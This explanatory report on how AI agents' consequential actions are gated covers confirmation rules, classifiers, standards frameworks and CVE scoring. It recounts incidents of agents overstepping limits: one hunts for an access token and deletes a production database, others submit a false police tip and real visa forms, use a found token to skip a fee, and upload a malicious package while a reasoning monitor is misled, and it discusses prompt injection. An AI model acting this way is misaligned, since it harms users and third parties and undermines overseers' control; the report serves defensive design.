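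The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how a destructive call can get past several parties that might have stopped it. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. According to a post on Bubbles, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, and searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway then deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it.

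A label on the shell tool would not have helped. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the call, or at least made the agent ask to leave the sandbox. A rule requiring approval for requests to outside servers would also have stopped it, as long as the person prompted for approval read the prompt. Wu and colleagues' respondents were most likely to approve this type of action without close review.

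Auto mode had rules against searching for usable credentials and destroying stored data, so it would have had a good chance of blocking the agent. But Anthropic had built it for Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Anthropic's model in another company's product. The classifier comes with the host product rather than the model, so it never checked the call.

Railway could tell that the volume belonged to the live system and that deleting it would also delete the backups, which no host could learn from the text of a command. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed this design more than the model.

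PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database*, which cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway let it delete volumes too. A token restricted to domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to judge whether the command was dangerous.

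## Confirmation rules for browser and computer-use agents

A rule about shell commands can match text such as `rm` or `git push`. Some agents operate a browser or a whole desktop much as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They can buy a train ticket, send a message or close an account without calling a tool named for that action, so a server's author has nothing to label. Developers therefore have to describe kinds of action, and a person or a program has to recognise each kind when it appears on the screen.

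### Clicks without names

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out the basic loop. The developer's program gives the model a task, and the model replies with a `computer_call` that contains a list of actions. The program carries them out in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the loop repeats until the model stops asking for actions. With invented values and some fields left out, one reply might be:

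```
{"type": "computer_call",
 "actions": [
   {"type": "click", "x": 412, "y": 530},
   {"type": "type", "text": "Please call me back"},
   {"type": "click", "x": 640, "y": 815}]}
```

The last click in the list might press "Search", "Save draft" or "Send". The coordinates are the same in each case, so a program has to identify the button from the screenshot or the page's code before running the list. If it waits for the next screenshot, the message may already have been sent.

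Google's *Computer use* lists, among the features of its Gemini 3.x models, an `intent` field in which the model explains each action. A host could show the explanation to the user or search it for words such as "pay". The field resembles the per-call label that SEP-1862 would add to MCP, but the model writes `intent` itself, and a model that has misunderstood the page will probably misdescribe the click too. Anthropic's auto mode classifier doesn't receive such explanations.

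A developer can enforce a rule about clicks in three ways. It can train the model to stop and ask, which lets the model consider the whole page but fails if the model misreads the page or obeys a prompt injection. It can have a separate classifier check the screenshot or the proposed action. It can also set fixed software rules, such as a list of blocked websites, which don't require interpreting the situation but can use only what software can reliably detect.

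### What the three companies ask for

OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, ran on a version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes refusals, confirmation prompts and monitoring as separate layers. Anthropic and Google also sell computer use to developers who build their own agents, and leave more of the decision to them. The Anthropic column below comes from an older copy of Anthropic's *Computer use* guide.

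| | OpenAI (Operator) | Anthropic (computer use) | Google (Gemini 3.x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm with the user | "Critical actions" | The next action, if a screenshot seems to contain a prompt injection | Developers can adjust built-in safety policy categories |
| Refuse or avoid | The agent refuses "high-risk tasks" | Developers should isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions | Developers should avoid critical decisions, sensitive data and actions where serious errors can't be corrected |
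| Means of enforcement | A mix of safeguards in the model and the product | A classifier for the confirmation; advice for the rest | Built-in policies; advice for the rest |
| Check for prompt injection | Monitoring for potential threats | On unless the developer asks Anthropic to turn it off | Off unless the developer turns it on |

Anthropic's confirmation rule relies on a classifier that checks what the page contains, not what the agent is about to do. It could therefore require confirmation for a harmless click on a page with planted text, but not for a large purchase on a page without any. Anthropic lets developers opt out because some agents run with nobody there to answer, which also means nobody is watching for those agents' mistakes.

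The advice in Google's *Computer use* comes closest to a general test. It covers errors that can't be corrected and, separately, sensitive data, so it also applies to reading a medical record. But it is meant for developers choosing a project, and an agent that starts on a suitable task, such as comparing prices, may still reach a page where a single click commits the user to something.

OpenAI says it chose its categories by drawing on its existing safety frameworks and earlier safety work on GPT-4o, then designed safeguards for the risks it had identified. A model also has to be able to recognise what a word like "critical" covers on a web page. Paying for a flight and deleting an account are easy cases, but Anthropic found in 2026 that many web forms are harder to classify.

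### A false tip to the police

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. The report sorts unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade a page-fetching tool's limits.

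In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. It wrote that it "may have information" and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" on a street named on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

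Anthropic's rules for the test barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This list of consequential actions was much like the others in this section, and it didn't rule out submitting forms.

The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they learned of it on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives the 8th. No one noticed when the form went through, so it was the spam filter and the department's review procedures that kept the tip from detectives.

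A clearer rule also failed in another test. Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude submitted the form several times because it expected "an additional confirmation page". Claude understood that it should stop before the final step but misjudged which click that was.

This may be the same case as one the New York Times reported, in which Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of them to May and 19 to August. None had been processed. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the model was supposed to use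 a practice form, and went to the live site after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. Cross gives no source for that detail.

Most lists of actions to confirm would miss the other cases. For instance, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the fee. The search was improper because it bypassed a restriction, and a rule about purchases, messages and deletions would not cover that. Auto mode's policy for Claude Code comes closer to covering it because it blocks searching for usable credentials.

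Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's definition, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This fits the database query well but the police tip badly, since nothing had blocked the model there. Anthropic explains the tip differently, saying that Claude was apparently just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but the police received a first-person statement about a killing, with nothing to mark it as an example.

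### Is submitting a form a consequential action?

It depends on the form. The table applies three of the wordings above to four ordinary cases. The answers are interpretations, because none of the wordings mentions forms.

| Form | "Critical action" (OpenAI) | Serious error that can't be corrected (Google) | Instructions in the police-tip test (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | No | No | Allowed |
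| Newsletter sign-up with the user's email address | Probably not | No: the user can unsubscribe | Barred: personal data |
| Anonymous false tip to the police | Yes | Probably, once someone acts on it | Allowed, unless "destructive" includes misleading people |
| Visa application | Yes | Possibly | Barred if it contains personal data |

Anthropic's instructions would have stopped the newsletter but not the false tip. The problem is the word "destructive", as it is in MCP, where sending a tip would count as non-destructive. After the event, Anthropic's report used a better phrase, "a sensitive form", but a model would still have to work out which forms are sensitive.

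A software rule could avoid that judgment by holding every form for the user's approval. Browsers usually send a search as a GET request, which by convention only fetches something, and a completed form as a POST request, which may change something on the server. A host that held every POST request would probably have caught both the tip and the visa applications. It would also interrupt the user constantly, because ordinary pages send POST requests to save a filter, record a visit or load more results. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that these interruptions would make the user less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

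In an automated test, there may be nobody to confirm a request, in which case the host would have to refuse it or send it to a copy of the website. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI is putting more weight on the model's own judgment. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and that they must also stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

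The revised Model Spec keeps fixed limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

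The Spec doesn't apply to Claude, but the police tip is a good test of the approach. A model that considered foreseeable consequences wouldn't need a rule about forms to realise that a false sighting could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and that whoever asked for "example tasks" didn't want that.

Most people would agree about the tip, but other cases are harder to agree on. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a complaint to a landlord, and the form requires a date the user never gave. The agent could estimate the date from old emails, leave the form unsent or interrupt the user at work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, thinks the Spec gives too little help with this kind of problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations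 support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict.

### Fixed categories or trained judgment

People can read a fixed category in advance and test it. If an agent must ask before every purchase, a user knows what to expect and a researcher can count the purchases that went through without a prompt. A rule enforced in software also holds when the model's reasoning is wrong. Anthropic investigated four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read the model's reasoning, but they missed this incident because the reasoning misled them. A block on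 outgoing connections would have stopped the upload regardless of the model's reasoning.

The best reply is that a list covers only what its writers imagined. The instructions for the random-page test covered log-ins, purchases and personal data, but whoever wrote them didn't think of a murder tip line. Adding "forms" to the list would fix that case but cause many needless prompts, and the next unforeseen case would probably involve something else.

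Trained judgment can handle unexpected situations, and there is some evidence that it improves. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These were hacking exercises, which are very different from filling in forms, and Anthropic is unsure how well the set-up reflects real use.

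Thirty per cent is still far too high to do without other protection. A model's judgment also tends to fail when it is needed, because a model that has misread its situation can't be relied on to notice the mistake. In the form-filling test, Claude missed the stopping point because it acted as if another page would follow, not because it resisted stopping. Anthropic accepts that alignment training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term.

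Separate classifiers offer a partial remedy. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three break-ins it studied in depth. It has also built tools that blocked every case in its October report in tests, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

The two approaches fail in different ways, so a developer has good reason to use both. Software can hold payments, account changes and submissions to unfamiliar sites for approval, and the model can be trained to recognize when other actions would hurt someone. Whether the software holds an action should not depend on the model's description of it. If nobody is available to approve the action, the agent should not take it. This will leave some users' tasks unfinished, but it would have kept an invented witness out of a homicide file.

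## Standards drafts and government frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each use their own words for the actions an agent should confirm, and they have no common standard to adopt. NIST took a first step towards one with its January 2025 workshop of about 140 experts. According to NIST, nobody had by then attempted a comprehensive taxonomy (system of categories) of agent tools. A shared vocabulary would let companies that build agents tell their customers what the agents' tools can and can't do, and let outside researchers report flaws by category of tool.

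That is a smaller aim than deciding which tools are dangerous, and only one of the participants' seven approaches asks about harm directly.

| Approach | What it asks | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What does the tool let the agent do? | Reading a file and deleting one are both file operations |
| Access | Can it reach outside resources, or write? | Adding a line and wiping a disk are both writes |
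| Risk | How severe and lasting is the possible harm, and can anyone reverse it? | The answer changes with the place where the agent runs |
| Reliability | Does the tool work, and can the model use it consistently? | A deletion tool can be perfectly reliable |
| Modality | Does it take text, robot commands or something else? | Web search and email both take text |
| Monitoring | How easily can people observe its effects? | Seeing a deletion doesn't undo it |
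| Autonomy | How far can the agent use it without the user? | The answer describes the host's settings more than the tool |

Some participants suggested combining several approaches. NIST's write-up, published in August 2025, offers two taxonomies as examples and recommends neither over the other.

The first sorts tools by purpose. Some, such as web search, help the model perceive its surroundings. Others, such as calculators and memory, help it reason, and the rest let it act. The last group has seven types, including running code, logging in, making phone calls and controlling machines. These types are useful as a checklist, since they would remind a developer who had thought only about files and email to consider digital wallets and robotic arms. They are a poor guide to danger, because a sandboxed code interpreter and unrestricted code execution fall under the same type.

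The second taxonomy combines what a tool may do with where it does it:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Looking things up in a fixed set of documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted project |
| **Untrusted environment** | Researching on the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

This is closer to a risk scale. Its rows separate agents that read strangers' text from those that don't, a distinction `openWorldHint` makes only loosely. But the grid doesn't account for how sensitive the data is, so an agent that looks up patients in a hospital's own records falls in the mildest cell. It also leaves out reversibility. NIST suggests adding finer levels of write access, and a distinction between adding data and permanently deleting it would fit there.

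### What NIST did next

NIST invited readers to build on the two taxonomies, but its own later work on agents has mostly classified other things.

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, asking companies and researchers about threats and defences. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

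More than a year after the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described "significant gaps in guidance", particularly on how to grant agents access to tools (*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security*, 2026).

Control overlays are the NIST project most likely to affect tool permissions. An overlay adapts a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the plan in August 2025, including one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as "proposed use cases", and the only outline NIST had posted was for predictive AI. A finished overlay would be a guideline for a type of system,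 so an agent that reads a calendar and one that moves money could fall under the same overlay.

In that title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it calls agents "SI agents" in its newer documents.

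*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) classifies incidents and sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, but the same deletion caused by a prompt injection would not, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker.

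*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks, written by five authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. NIST published it on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement, it has a new index of attacks on agents, and its categories include an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It should help people describe how an attacker tricked an agent into calling `delete_file`, but a host's maker would still have to decide whether that call needs approval.

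NIST is also working on agent identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. This work is relevant to the authority a tool acts with, which was the weak point at PocketOS.

### Tool misuse in the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, has a voluntary Top 10 for Agentic Applications, currently in its 2026 edition. According to Auth0, a company that sells login software, the list ranks types of risk from most to least critical. The first is an attacker changing the agent's goal. The second is "tool misuse and exploitation" (ASI02), in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way.

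Zealynx's *OWASP ASI02 Explained*, from a security auditing firm, gives three conditions for this risk:

- a tool has more privilege than the task needs;
- its description is ambiguous or contains planted instructions;
- several tools together produce a result that nobody authorised any one of them to deliver.

The first condition covers the PocketOS token, and the third covers the lethal trifecta, which MCP's labels can't express. OWASP's approach is therefore better suited to combinations of tools and excess authority than labeling each tool.

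The drawback is that the list doesn't separate dangerous tools from safe ones. Any tool can be misused, and a very destructive one can be used properly. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI02* includes deletions on live systems among its examples of misuse, but only where an attacker has induced them. A developer can use the list to check a design for weaknesses, but can't look up `delete_contact` in it. (OWASP's separate scoring system, AIVSS, grades how severe an agent's vulnerabilities are.)

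### Singapore's framework and two protocol drafts

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote it. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as guidance to organisations on deploying agents responsibly, with technical and non-technical measures. The first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and limiting an agent's risks, so it starts with the deployment rather than a list of tools.

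The agency revised the framework on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update incorporated industry feedback and added case studies. It also covers third-party agents and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This bias matters for any rule that depends on human approval, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

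Engineers have also proposed building human approval into internet protocols. CHEQ, a 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a person could confirm an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Anyone can submit an internet-draft, and submission gives it no official standing. Each version expires after six months, so the 2025 text has lapsed.

WebMCP, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium is developing, would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. One proposal would add a human-in-the-loop hint to those tools. The hint would help with clicks that have no names, because a page's author knows which button files a form. A police department could mark its tip form, for example. But the hint would have the same trust problem as MCP's labels, and browsers don't have to follow a community group's specification, because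 it is not a web standard.

### Why the EU's high-risk list doesn't settle it

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it contains a list of high-risk cases. The list sorts AI systems by what people use them for, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. (AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.)

Suppose two companies each connect an agent to the same `send_email` tool, with identical code and labels. The first company's agent filters job applications and emails the rejections. Its system is high-risk because filtering applicants is a listed use. The second company's agent emails colleagues to book meeting rooms, so the high-risk rules don't apply.

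This makes sense for the harms the Act is mainly concerned with. An unfair decision hurts a rejected applicant whether it arrives by email or by post. But the Act doesn't specify which tool calls the makers of agent software should hold for approval, only that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, including by stopping it. And an agent that could wipe a retailer's stock records may not count as high-risk, because managing stock isn't a listed use.

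US bank supervisors also start from how an AI system is used. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the system has been given and how much human oversight it has, more than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Examiners "may" use the framework, and its risk tiers are illustrative, so each bank still has to work out its own.

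### Tiers that organisations write for themselves

Stanford University is one organisation that has done so. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* requires staff to classify every AI system as low, moderate or high risk before they deploy it, and to update the classification when its capabilities change. A system is high-risk if it meets any of three conditions:

- it handles administrative data, other high-risk data or health information, or makes tool calls that affect them;
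- it can act with some autonomy across the university's main record systems without human oversight;
- it can take actions that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

A high-risk system needs human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch. The first condition applies even to an agent that only reads patient records.

The low tier also applies to systems that meet "any" of its conditions, such as serving only internal informational purposes. Under a literal reading, an internal agent that can delete records could be both low and high risk. Stanford presumably intends the higher tier to apply in such cases.

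These tiers grade a whole system, as the TrustX framework does, but Stanford also lists actions that need a person's approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. A host's maker could turn most of this list into rules. But the list is broad, and correcting a student's phone number might count as updating an official record.

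AWS, by contrast, has customers grade each action. In its *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous" and run unattended. Medium-risk actions are "notify" actions, which run but are reported to an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules that its gateway enforces before the agent can act. It also recommends giving reviewers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning and the likely impact.

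A second page in the same guide, AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, divides actions differently. It requires no approval for reading, one reviewer for even a low-risk write, and something stricter for money transfers, deletions and external messages, such as several reviewers or approval through a separate channel. A small change that anyone can undo would therefore need a reviewer under this page but not under the first, so a customer who follows both would have to choose.

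On the second page, AWS is more careful about how tool calls are classified. It warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, since planted text could lead the model to rate a dangerous call as low-risk. It recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's assessment only as an extra input. AWS also advises against open-ended permissions that approve every future action of one type. Many Claude Code users have granted broader permissions than this advice allows.

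### One deletion under each scheme

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the agent instead proposes a command that would permanently delete the whole customer table, which has no backup. The comparison table shows how each scheme would treat that command. Stanford's row covers the case where the data is the university's own.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the deletion falls |
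|---|---|---|
| NIST, by purpose | Tools | "Running code", if the agent types the command; the taxonomy mentions databases only as something to read |
| NIST, by access | Tools and their environment | "Write" or "constrained write", in a trusted environment |
| OWASP | Ways an agent can fail | Tool misuse, since the agent went beyond its task |
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI systems | High-risk only if the system's use is |
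| Stanford | Systems, plus a list of actions | High risk; the deletion needs a person's approval |
| AWS, first scheme | Actions | "Approve" |
| AWS, second scheme | Actions | Stricter approval, possibly by several people |

Only Stanford and AWS directly say whether the command should wait, and they agree, but this is an easy case. If the agent tried to look up one customer's medical details, AWS's second scheme would let it proceed because it is only reading, while Stanford would treat the system as high-risk.

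All three also depend on somebody knowing that the deletion is irreversible or, under the broader rules, that it is a deletion at all. Before April 2026, someone at PocketOS could reasonably have put deleting a storage volume in a middle tier because backups existed, but the backups were in the same volume. The accuracy of a tier depends on what its author knows about the system, and a general framework can't supply that knowledge.

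### Whether the drafts lead practice

Standards drafts and government frameworks mostly follow industry practice. The stated aim of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is to foster "industry-led" standards and protocols that the developer community maintains (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative"*). Much of the input to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came from companies describing what they already do. Anthropic's response, for example, drew on its own approval workflows, configurable tool permissions and models built to pause before high-impact actions.

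The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup of more than 80 responses, found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Trade associations wanted voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. The most cited frameworks included OWASP's lists and several of NIST's own, so the companies NIST is asking for advice are to some extent referring it back to its own work.

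The OWASP list has similar origins. In a Microsoft post, Pete Bryan, a security researcher at the company, describes "our goal" for the list as helping the whole industry, which suggests that Microsoft helped produce it. Zealynx's examples of tool misuse include an attack involving WhatsApp that another security firm, Invariant Labs, reported in April 2025, well before the list's 2026 edition.

Agencies can also turn a request into guidance fairly quickly. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the government's existing definitions of an incident didn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. By October, NIST and the two security agencies had defined the term "control incident". In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to NIST's main incident response guide as future work. NIST hasn't moved as quickly on tools, perhaps because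 no large company has pressed it for a list of dangerous ones.

The guidance is ahead of many products on controls outside the model. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two security companies argued for at least one layer of fixed rules there, and some respondents cited attacks that got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default, so even a document that only recorded what careful companies do would help their makers improve. It would also have to suit small developers. ACT, a trade association for app makers, warned CAISI against assuming that everyone has the resources of a large cloud company.

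Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, the catalogue that the software industry has used for decades to give each known flaw a single name.

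## Software vulnerabilities: CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to a specific software flaw. CVE-2025-5276, for example, is a flaw in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into simply formatted text. A vendor's notice, a scanner's report and a news story can all refer to the flaw by that identifier. Agent tools have no such identifier, and two servers can each offer a tool called `delete_file` that runs different code.

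### Who names a flaw and who scores it

Several organisations share the work, but each has a fairly well-defined job.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Pay for the catalogue | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Run the catalogue | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |
| Assign identifiers | CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software companies, open-source projects and security firms |
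| Maintain the severity standard | FIRST, an international association of security response teams |
| Score each flaw | Usually the numbering authority, or CISA if the authority gives no score |
| List the affected products | NIST, in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) |

A numbering authority covers an agreed set of products, often its own. Microsoft, for instance, assigns identifiers to flaws in its own software. An authority of last resort handles products that no other authority covers.

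The standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The NVD copies new CVE records within about an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" them, mainly by listing the affected versions in a format that lets a company's software check automatically whether the company runs one of them.

Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every flaw itself, even if the numbering authority had already done so. It no longer does this routinely, though users can ask for a second score (NIST, 2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that nearly 80% of participants in the CVE programme supplied their own scores by August 2025. The company that made the flawed software is therefore often the only one to score the flaw, much as the developer of an MCP server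 labels its tools.

NIST told the inspectors that submitters might give biased scores, but provided no evidence that they do. A vendor may also score more accurately than an outsider because it knows details that aren't public. Even so, readers can see a disagreement about a flaw's severity only if the flaw has two scores.

### Funding and backlog

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE was about to lapse. CISA extended the contract late on the night before it was due to expire, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later called it a contract administration problem and denied that there had been a funding shortage. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. Sources cited in Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) say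 the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

The US government alone still pays for the CVE catalogue, which the whole world uses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries help fund and run a successor. A planned amendment to the 2027 US defence bill would write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, August 2026).

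The NVD has had more lasting trouble. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the database's funding, but didn't renew it for 2024. In February 2024 the contract for the analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST hired a new contractor in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that meeting that deadline would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

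Meanwhile, CISA had started its own enrichment programme. The two agencies used the same contractor but didn't coordinate, and they duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched only flaws that meet its priority criteria and listed the rest as "lowest priority". It also shortened the queue by moving backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category without analysing the flaws in them.

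AI tools that find flaws are making the problem worse. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If the two counts are comparable, the average rate roughly doubled, from about 260 a day before 18 September to about 540 a day after it.

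In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records. It proposes measures such as how often a record needs correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines. Starks found experts sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released baseline figures (*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

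A similar catalogue of agent tools would probably have the same difficulty. Naming items takes little effort, even when there are many, but analysing each one takes skilled people, and the number of MCP tools is already large and constantly changing.

### One score worked by hand

A CVSS 3.1 base score comes from eight questions about a flaw. Each answer has a fixed weight, except the answer about scope, which selects the version of the formula. The table describes a very serious flaw. Anyone on the internet can exploit it without an account and without tricking a user, and can then read, change or shut down everything on the system.

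| Metric | What it asks | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must another person take part? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the harm cross into components with separate security? | Unchanged | – |
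| Confidentiality | How much information leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker disrupt the system? | High | 0.56 |

The formula adds a number for the impact to a number for how easy the attack is:

```
impact         = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³]                = 5.87
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85        = 3.89
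base score     = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
```

If the attack instead works only when a user clicks a link, the weight for user interaction drops from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. This moves the flaw from "critical" (9.0 and above) to "high" (7.0 to 8.9). If the scorer also decides that the scope has changed, a different version of the formula gives 9.6, which makes the flaw critical again.

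The CVSS weights are less exact than they look. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier critics who found no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula.

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. This version drops the scope metric, which scorers had found confusing, and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It distinguishes passive user interaction, such as opening a page, from active interaction, such as dismissing a warning. It also replaces the formula with a table of scores based on experts' rankings of groups of similar flaws.

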